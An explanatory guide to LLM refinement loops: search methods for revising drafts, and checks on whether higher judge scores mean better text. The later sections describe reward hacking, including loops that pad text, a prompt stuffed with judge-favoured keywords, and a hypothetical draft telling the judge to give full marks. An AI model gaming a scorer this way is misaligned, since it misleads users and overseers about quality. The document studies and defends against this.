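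The share of dead ends matters most. If there were no dead ends and every faulty draft had the same 30% chance of being fixed, one long chain would succeed 98% of the time. The number of steps per revision also matters. If a revision takes two steps, one for the feedback and one for the rewrite, the budget covers four drafts with one revision each. This approach succeeds 49% of the time, barely more often than 12 new drafts.

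A builder can estimate these numbers for a real task by writing 20 drafts, revising each three times, and counting how many were right at first, became right, or never improved. If each revision has a 30% chance of fixing a fixable draft, three revisions will miss about a third of the fixable drafts, so some of the drafts that never improved will have needed more attempts.

### Making the new drafts different

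New drafts are little help if they all make the same mistake. *Scattered Forest Search*, a method for writing programs by Light, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SFS*, varies both the starting points and the revisions:

1. The model writes several first programs, each with a different instruction, such as to aim for speed or for readability.
2. The system runs each program on a set of tests. In most of the experiments, the model had written these tests itself.
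3. The model reads the results and proposes several directions for improvement, such as returning a whole list instead of its first element.
4. The system chooses a program and a direction, and the model makes that one change.
5. The system tests the new program and uses the result to update its estimate of how promising that program and direction are.
6. The model records whether the change helped. Later prompts include this note, even when they concern a different program.

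The fourth step has to balance directions that have worked against those the system has hardly tried. For direction *d* from program *s*, it calculates

*Q*(*s*, *d*) + *c* √(ln *n*(*s*) / *n*(*s*, *d*)),

and takes the direction with the highest value. *Q* is the estimated score, *n*(*s*, *d*) is the number of times the system has tried this direction, and *n*(*s*) is the total for all directions from that program. The second term is large for a neglected direction and shrinks with each attempt. The constant *c* sets how much weight it gets.

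Light and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using GPT-3.5 and ten programs per problem. They recorded how often any of the ten was correct and how often the one the system submitted was correct.

| Method | Submitted program correct | Any program correct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, same prompt | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Independent programs, each with a line of nonsense verse in the prompt | 74.4% | 81.9% |
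| Independent programs, different coding styles | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| Independent programs, different roles ("You are a perfectionist") | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| One chain of revisions | 68.1% | 83.1% |
| Scattered Forest Search | 82.5% | 89.0% |
| Without varied instructions and directions | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| Without several starting points | 79.4% | 86.3% |
| Without shared notes | 81.9% | 86.3% |

Variety accounts for most of the gain. Removing the varied instructions and directions hurt performance the most, and even lines from "Jabberwocky" helped. Programs written independently in different roles solved only about one problem fewer than the full method, so on this test a builder could get nearly all of the benefit from ten different prompts without any revision.

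Revising programs in a chain produced a correct program more often than sampling them independently from a single prompt, but led to a correct submission less often. The loop either lost correct programs or failed to identify them as correct. Storing every version would prevent the losses, and better tests would help identify the correct programs.

The full method also found a correct program more often on 200 harder problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. It found one for 32.5% of them, compared with 23.0% for independent programs from one prompt. But the submitted program was correct for only 20.5% of problems with the full method and 19.5% with independent programs, because selecting programs with the model's own tests often gave the wrong one. Light and colleagues didn't report APPS results for independent programs from varied prompts, so it is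 unclear how much of the advantage came from revision.

### Asking for a larger rewrite

A larger rewrite, a compromise between revising a draft and starting again, can change the structure while keeping the facts and phrases that work. In Gu and colleagues' mathematics tests, the prompt "Please re-answer" led to better results than asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer. Showing the model only its latest answer also worked slightly better than showing it all its answers so far. Both findings suggest that when a loop stalls, it is worth trying a prompt that ties the model less closely to what it has already written.

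Another kind of large rewrite combines two drafts. *MEMETRON* (Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2025) applied this to ordinary chatbot requests, starting with 16 answers to each request from a small Llama model. In each of three rounds, the model merged pairs of good answers, keeping ideas that fit together and choosing the more accurate one where they conflicted. It then refined each merged answer by simulated annealing.

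The scoring model's average rating of the answers rose by about 7.2 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 2.0 in the third. However, the method could generate up to 1,152 more answers per request, so comparing its results with the original 16 isn't fair. The same model also guided the search. A convincing test would generate the same total number of answers independently and have people compare the best answers from each method.

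### Choosing which draft to revise

Once a loop has several drafts, it must choose which to revise next. Revising the best draft makes sense until many attempts have failed to improve it. At that point, a weaker draft that the loop has rarely revised may be a better choice.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, treat choosing which program to revise next as a *bandit problem*. In this problem, a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payoffs. Here each program is a machine and each revision is a play, which wins if the revised program solves the problem. Unlike in a casino, every play also adds a new machine, because the revised program can itself be revised.

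Their method, REx, works as follows:

1. Start with a blank program. Revising it means writing a new program from scratch.
2. For each program, draw a random number between 0 and 1 from a distribution that reflects how promising it is.
3. Revise the program with the highest number, showing the model a test that it failed.
4. If the new program passes every test, stop. Otherwise, add one to the old program's count of failures, add the new program to the collection, and return to the second step.

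The distribution in the second step is

Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*),

where *h* is the share of tests the program passes, *N* is the number of failed revisions, and *C* controls how much the pass rate matters. The average of this distribution is

(1 + *Ch*) / (2 + *C* + *N*).

The paper prints 2*C* in the denominator, which doesn't match its distribution. For the blank program, Tang and colleagues leave out the terms with *C*, so the average is 1/(*N* + 2). This matches the estimate in the previous section for a draft with *N* failures and no other information.

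The table shows the averages with *C* = 20, a value that worked well on the harder tasks.

| Failed revisions | Passes 8 of 10 tests | Passes 4 of 10 tests | Blank program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Revisions of the better program can fail about 20 times before its average falls to that of the weaker program with no failures. But because the method draws random numbers, it will sometimes choose the weaker program much earlier. The averages are far too high to be realistic chances of success, since revising a program that passes eight tests out of ten rarely has a 77% chance of producing a solution. This does little harm because REx only uses the averages to compare programs.

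Tang and colleagues tested REx mainly with GPT-4, on programming problems, visual puzzles and a software verification task. In the verification task, the model has to find a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop, which helps prove the program correct. They compared REx with always revising the best program, with giving each program a fixed number of revisions, and with revising a fixed set of programs in turn.

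REx needed about half as many model calls as the best alternative on the hardest programming problems, 2 to 5 times fewer on the verification task, and 1.1 to 1.6 times fewer on the puzzles. It saved no calls on the easiest programming problems. With the full budget, usually 300 calls, REx solved only modestly more problems than the other methods. Tang and colleagues expect progress on the hardest problems to come more from better models than from better ways of organising the search.

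### Keeping drafts with different strengths

REx gives each program a single score, which can hide useful differences. One version of an article might have the best opening and another the clearest explanation, even if both score lower on average than a third. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps such versions. It improves a language model's instructions for a task, and records how well each set of instructions does on every question in a test set.

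The program first finds the best score on each question and the sets of instructions that achieved it. It then drops any set if another scores at least as well on every question and better on at least one. It chooses among the remaining sets at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each has the best score. If three sets have the best score on six, three and one of ten questions, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

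GEPA chooses instructions from a collection, and a model revises them after reading how they performed on a small batch of training questions. *AdaGEPA* (2026) states explicitly that the revision joins the collection only if it has a higher average score on that batch than the instructions it revises. GEPA therefore accepts revisions greedily, and gets its variety from the choice of which instructions to revise.

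Agrawal and colleagues compared this choice with two simpler ones, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. All the results are for Qwen3 8B.

| Which instructions to revise | Multi-step questions | Following instructions | Checking claims | Protecting privacy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original instructions) | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| The best so far | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
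| One of the top four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Any that lead on some question | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points on average, about twice as much as always revising the best instructions. In an example run, the search that revised only the best found one improvement early and used the rest of its budget failing to improve it further. Keeping the top four did no better than keeping one. The four candidates with the highest averages may well be closely related and share the same weaknesses, so the number of candidates matters less than how much they differ.

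The evidence comes from one small model and four tasks. A loop that keeps only the best version can also do well when feedback is rich. Feedback Descent works this way and sometimes beat GEPA.

*optimize_anything* (2026) extends GEPA's rule to any text that a program can score, including texts with several scores instead of several test questions. For an article, the scores might be accuracy, structure and ease of reading. With only three scores, at most a few drafts can have the best result on any of them. Each score also needs to be reliable, or the loop will keep a draft because of one lucky rating.

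### Many peaks

These remedies assume that a search can get stuck in several places. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to map those places. They used language models to design algorithms for six tasks, such as packing bins and planning delivery routes. Each search kept 20 candidates at a time and tested up to 2,000 in all. They drew a graph with a point for every candidate and a line from each candidate to those the model had derived from it.

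The graphs had many separate peaks, often with similar scores. They had no *funnel*, a shape in which the peaks get higher towards one central region, so that climbing from one to the next leads to the best. The candidates also had few connections, averaging 2.2 to 4.8 each on the travelling salesman task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining local search with random restarts or occasional long jumps.

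Part of this picture comes from how the graph was built. If every candidate had one parent, the average number of lines per candidate would be just under two for any task. A candidate with three failed revisions also looks like a peak, although a fourth might have improved it. The graph includes only the revisions that the search tried, so many of its peaks may just be candidates that it revised too few times.

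Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, provide more direct evidence of separate peaks. They improved prompts by deleting words, often until the result was ungrammatical. In one test, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" did better than the full sentence. They ran greedy search several times from the same prompt, trying deletions in a different random order each time, and it stopped at different prompts with quite different accuracy. Deleting any one word from these final prompts brought no gain, so they were local optima for single-word deletions.

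They also compared two ways of searching more widely, each with 1,000 prompts. Random search deleted words without using earlier results, while evolutionary search built on the prompts that had worked. They cite earlier work on tuning machine learning systems to note that random search can do better when good local optima are close together. In their own tests, evolutionary search did better, and its lead grew as the prompts became longer and good versions rarer. The same reasoning applies to new drafts. Writing ten and keeping the best works well if one draft in five is good, but if only one in a thousand is, the search has to build on partial successes.

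### When one draft is enough

Greedy acceptance only determines whether a rewrite replaces the draft it came from, so a loop can use it and still restart or keep several drafts, as GEPA does. The finding that greedy acceptance is often sufficient is therefore compatible with there being many peaks. The disagreement is about whether one starting point is enough.

REx's results suggest that how well greedy acceptance works depends on the difficulty of the problem. Tang and colleagues ranked each method at each of its settings by how many problems it solved and how quickly. Always revising the best program, which amounts to greedy acceptance, came first on the two easier levels of programming problems, but seventh on the hardest level, sixth on the verification task and ninth on the puzzles. Yitao Li's tests, in which annealing did not help, were more like the easy cases, since greedy search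 improved the tumour rules within a few rounds.

A single start can also be enough when there are many peaks, if they are about equally high. On most of the algorithm design tasks that Liu, Zhang and colleagues studied, about 80% of candidates scored in the best fifth of the range, so a greedy search that gets stuck among them loses little. On a task that involved finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of candidates were far from the best, so the starting point could matter much more.

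Zhang and colleagues found that novelty alone barely predicted whether a search succeeded, so variety for its own sake is not the solution. A builder can check whether more starting drafts are worthwhile by refining five quite different drafts of the same text with greedy acceptance. If their final scores are similar, one starting draft is probably enough for that kind of task. If the scores are far apart, the next part of the budget should go to new drafts, each revised two or three times before the loop selects which to continue.

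## Checking that a higher score means a better text

A refinement loop searches for the text that its scorer rates highest. That may not be the best text, because every scorer makes mistakes. Some mistakes rank a worse text above a better one, and a more powerful search is more likely to find such a text. *Overfitting the scorer*, which researchers often call reward hacking, means raising the score by exploiting these mistakes without raising *true quality*, which is what the user wants from the text. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that quality may fall or stay the same while this happens.

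### Picking the best of many drafts

In the simplest case, a model writes *n* independent drafts without revising them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation.

The variance of the score is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value of

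*n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) φ(*x*) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ its cumulative function. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version of this integral. For 100 drafts it comes to 2.51, so the best-scoring draft has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. When both averages are 0, it is

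E[quality | score] = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected quality is half the score, or about 1.8, and the other half is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

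Picking the best-scoring draft is still worthwhile, since the average draft has a quality of 0. Generating more drafts also keeps helping, because expected quality is half the score and so rises with it. Gao and colleagues note that under these assumptions quality can't fall as the score rises. If it does fall, the errors must have a different pattern.

One such pattern is a rare but large scoring error. Suppose one draft in 200 contains something the scorer overrates so much that the draft always wins, such as a sentence telling the judge to give full marks, and that these drafts are of average quality. The last column of the table shows the result.

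| Drafts | Best score | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect scorer | Quality with the rare mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The best number of drafts is about 40. A set of ten rarely includes a draft that the scorer overrates, but a set of 1,000 almost certainly includes at least one, which is then selected for its high score.

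*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work, treats the two patterns as different forms of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the *regressional* form, the score only partly tracks the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. Discounting high scores, here by half, can correct for this. In the *extremal* form, the relation between score and goal changes at extreme values, which is harder to anticipate because the change doesn't show up in ordinary drafts.

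Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in an experiment with GPT-3 models. A large scoring model stood in for human judgment, and smaller models trained on its verdicts picked the best of *n* answers. As *n* grew, the large model's rating of the chosen answer rose and then fell. It closely followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the output away from ordinary answers, and α and β depend on the scorer. The rating peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Since *d* grows slowly, from 1.2 for ten answers to 2.4 for 1,000, the decline may appear only after a great many answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Scorers that were larger or trained on more data led to better answers.

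### How rewriting changes the problem

The drafts in a refinement loop aren't independent. A passage that the scorer overrates carries over into the next draft, and the next rewrite can add another like it. The feedback also shows the model what the scorer rewards, so a trick that would appear in one independent draft in a million might take only a few rewrites to find. But feedback speeds up real repairs in the same way, so the rule that half the score is real no longer holds, and the real share could be higher or lower.

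A draft also has a limited number of real faults, and rewrites may keep raising the score after those are repaired. In an invented example, a draft has eight faults, and each rewrite either repairs one, which adds 1 point to both score and quality, or adds padding, which adds 1 point to the score but takes half a point off quality. The chance of a repair is 10% for each remaining fault, so it starts at 80% and falls by 10 points with each repair.

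| Rewrites | Gain in score | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 30 | −3.5 |

Each of these rewrites raises the score by one point, so greedy acceptance keeps them all. But quality peaks after nine rewrites, and from the twenty-second on, the text is worse than the first draft, even though the score is still rising.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case in which a loop rewrote a prompt for a model that had to find defects and explain its reasoning. A judge checked the explanations and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The loop arrived at a prompt that made the model begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of those keywords. According to Wahi, the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

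### When the same model writes and judges

Many loops use the same model to rewrite the text and to score it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model graded an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The loop ran for five rewrites, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles. Three human raters graded each version with the same rubric. They saw one essay at a time, and no rater saw two versions from the same series.

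With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which dropped for the last version. People saw steady improvement in only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation. Their scores for the other parts, such as depth and style, levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few. GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the human scores for its later essays rose.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether each role saw one or three earlier versions. With GPT-3.5, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores when both roles saw the same number of versions, and it was wider when both saw three. When one role saw one version and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. The same model also gave scores close to the human ones when it rated each essay without any history. It was evidently able to grade the essays, and something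 about the shared conversation made its scores less accurate.

Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads the two copies to misread the rubric in the same way. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because there were only 23 essays and a gap that is statistically significant in one setting but not in another doesn't prove that the settings differ. The models are also several generations old.

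One sample series of revisions shows how a judge's preferences can shape a text. The original essay, about a student who starts a choral speaking team, ends with a joke about finishing in the top three. The judge's feedback called for deeper reflection, and the next version added two sentences after the joke to spell out the lesson about leadership. The mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. The following version was identical, but its mark for detail fell from 9 to 7.

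Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a growing gap between model and human scores even under greedy acceptance. Six models translated sentences into English from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, listed the errors in their translations, and rewrote the translations for ten rounds. Each model scored its own work. For three of the models, a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from the start and 50 from the end. The table shows how far each model's score exceeded the human score, on a scale with a range of 25 points.

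| Model | Excess at the start | Excess after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human scores did not measurably improve. By an automatic measure, the translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, which may be why the models gave them higher scores. In one example, the source sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4's translation described rats that had developed it. Over two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated". Its own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11. When a scorer with access to a correct translation pointed out the errors, without saying how to fix them, two rewrites raised the human score to −1.

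Xu, Zhu and colleagues call the gap self-bias, but a model's favouritism toward its own writing is probably only part of the cause. A greedy loop keeps the rewrites that its judge overrates, so the gap would grow with any imperfect judge, even one that didn't write the text. The paper's results show the effect of selection without rewriting. When LLaMA2-7B picked the best of several independent translations, the gap grew from 8.8 points for one translation to 20.9 for the best of 32.

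A paraphrasing test is better evidence of favouritism. Three models reworded another system's translations without trying to improve them. The rewording lowered quality on an automatic measure, but the models treated their own versions as improvements.

### Tests on newer models

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) adapted FunSearch, a method for discovering mathematical programs, to invent recipes for a baking contest. A model repeatedly wrote new recipes after seeing the best earlier ones. During the search, a scorer rated taste, appearance, creativity and crowd appeal, along with a short story about the recipe. Afterwards, four language models rated the winning recipes for creativity from 1 to 5.

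Repeated search raised the loop's own score from 4.00 with a single round to 4.71, but the outside creativity score stayed at about 4.1. Running 5, 15 or 30 rounds gave creativity scores of 3.92, 3.84 and 3.93, so more rounds brought no clear gain. A set of 30 human entries averaged 3.64. The choice of scorer made more difference than the number of rounds. Recipes chosen by a 17-billion-parameter model scored 0.16 points lower for creativity than those chosen by an 8-billion-parameter model.

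This doesn't prove that the loop exploited its scorer. The scorer mostly rated qualities other than creativity, so the recipes could have become tastier without becoming more creative, and nobody cooked them to check. The scorer's effect was also modest, since scorer size and sampling temperature together explained only about 2% of the variation in creativity. However, the larger scorer was also one of the four final judges, which should have favoured the recipes it had chosen. Those recipes still did worse, which strengthens the finding.

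Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, report a case where an outside check supports the refinement loop. Over five rounds, their system revised 30 machine learning papers, most of which had been rejected by a conference. It could run new experiments as well as edit the text. An AI reviewer with no memory of earlier versions scored every version and supplied the feedback in most rounds. A second AI system, Stanford Reviewer, also scored every version, but the revising system never saw its reviews.

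The average score from the reviewer inside the loop rose from 5.37 for the original to 6.53 for the best revision. The average from Stanford Reviewer, which was outside the loop, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. The second gain is a little over half as large as the first, but the two reviewers may spread their scores differently, so the difference isn't necessarily due to overfitting.

The outside gain may also be too high, because it uses the version that Stanford Reviewer scored highest. If its scores for papers of equal quality varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.56, picking the highest of five would produce a gain of 0.65 without any improvement in the paper. The upward trend in its average score from round to round is therefore better evidence of improvement. The kind of improvement is also plausible, since the revisions resolved 128 of 150 complaints about execution, such as missing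 experiments, but only 2 of 18 about the idea itself.

A loop can also damage a text without exploiting the scorer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* compared each version of a table with a correct answer withheld from the loop. On financial tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 over seven rewrites by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and 12% of the tables were severely damaged. On a more varied collection, average accuracy hardly changed.

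Removing the judge's comments made no difference to the average loss on 99 financial tables, which suggests that the rewriting itself caused the loss. An instruction to preserve the table's structure, tested without feedback, cut severe damage on the financial tables from 3.6% to 0.8%. The judge didn't detect the damage, and picking the version it scored highest gave a worse result on those tables than keeping the first draft.

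### Keeping a second scorer outside the loop

The first check is to have a second scorer rate the first draft, the last, and a few in between, without showing its ratings or comments to the model that does the writing. If the loop's score rises while the second scorer's stays flat, the extra rounds were probably wasted. An easy preliminary step is to rate the final draft afresh with the loop's own scorer, but this removes only the random part of the scoring error.

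A loop that rewrites prompts can use a set of examples it doesn't train on as the outside scorer. *AutoRefine* (2026) does this for a prompt that tells a model how to judge code. It revises the prompt for at most five rounds using one set of labelled examples, and picks the final version using another set.

An outside scorer misses the errors that it shares with the scorer used in the search. In the calculation with 100 drafts, the winner had an expected score of 3.5 and a quality of 1.8. An outside scorer with independent errors would rate it 1.8 on average, which is correct. But if the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the outside rating would average 2.7, which still includes half of the inflation. Two language models could easily both overrate texts with the same padding. A different kind of scorer, such as a list of facts that the text must contain, should share fewer errors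 with the one used in the search.

The outside scorer also needs testing on enough examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge adjusted on 15 sets of code agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% on the full collection of 54.

If a question has a definite answer, the judge should work it out before reading the candidate. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a judge without a reference answer rewards plausibility. It also reports that making the judge commit to its own answer first cut its acceptance rate for wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This doesn't help with essays, which have no single correct answer.

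An outside scorer stops being independent once the builder uses it to choose drafts or adjust the loop. The builder then needs another set of texts or another scorer for the final estimate.

### Asking people to compare early and late drafts

The second check is to show people an early draft and a late one, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which is better. An early rewrite is a more useful comparison than the first draft, because the first rewrite often produces most of the improvement. If people prefer the tenth version to the original but not to the second version, the last eight rounds were unnecessary. A language model's preference for the later version, like Gemini's for the settled abstracts, can't replace this check.

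The number of comparisons needed depends on how often people prefer the late draft. If they prefer it 70% of the time, about 50 comparisons on different texts will usually reveal the preference. If they prefer it 60% of the time, it takes about 200.

Human raters can make the same mistakes as the scorer. Earlier studies cited in the table-recognition paper found that invented references and attractive formatting can sway both human and machine judges. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba would probably have preferred the more fluent version of the sentence about the rats. Raters therefore need the source material, or whatever else would expose a factual error, and enough time to use it. They may also overlook a fact missing from both drafts, so somebody should compare the late draft with the original notes too.

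### Separating the judge from the author

The third measure is to give the judge a fresh context for every draft, with the task and the rubric but no earlier drafts, comments or scores. The essay experiment and a test on newer models both support this. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a made-up earlier score below the pass mark of 4.

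Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of texts it passed dropped by 22 percentage points. In a further test on one model and one task, neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor telling the model to disregard the earlier score reduced the effect.

This effect is the opposite of the one in the essay experiment, where the judge became too generous. A loop can therefore reject a real improvement because the judge saw an old score, or accept a false one because of a shared conversation. Leaving the history out of the judge's prompt avoids both errors.

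Separate contexts don't remove preferences that come from the model itself. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) notes that models favour their own outputs even when nothing identifies the author. In the translation experiment, each step received only the latest version or feedback, without the full history, and the gap still grew. A judge from a different model family is a further safeguard, though it may share some of the same preferences. A judge with no history also can't detect that a rewrite has dropped something from an earlier draft, so that needs a separate comparison.

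### Stopping when the outside score turns

The outside score can also determine when to stop. The loop saves every draft, the outside scorer rates them, and the loop ends when the outside score starts to fall, even if the loop's own score is still rising. The user gets the draft from just before the fall. A single drop may be noise, so it makes sense to wait for a second one or rate the drafts again.

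Khalaf and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this rule. They prove that for methods that select among independent drafts, such as picking the best of *n*, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the selection gets stronger. If quality has risen and begun to fall, selecting more strongly would not make it rise again.

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the only good drafts are those between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the score and those in the top one in 10,000. The chance that the highest-scoring draft is good is then about 50% with eight drafts, 2% with 100 and almost 100% with 100,000, so quality changes direction twice as the number of drafts grows. Such a scorer would be unusual, and for most scorers it is reasonable to expect only one change of direction. But the theorem doesn't cover rewriting, where each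 draft depends on the last.

The rule can also stop too soon. In the essay experiment, the human scores for GPT-4's middle versions lagged behind the judge's scores and then rose. If quality levels off without falling, as it did in the translation experiment, there is no downturn to detect, and the loop should stop when the outside score stops rising.

For a loop that will run many times, a pilot gives a more reliable stopping point than the scores of any single text. The builder can run the loop for ten rounds on 50 typical texts, average the outside scores for each round, and set the round limit where the average is highest. Averaging over 50 texts reduces the random error by a factor of about seven, although the best round for a particular text may come earlier or later.
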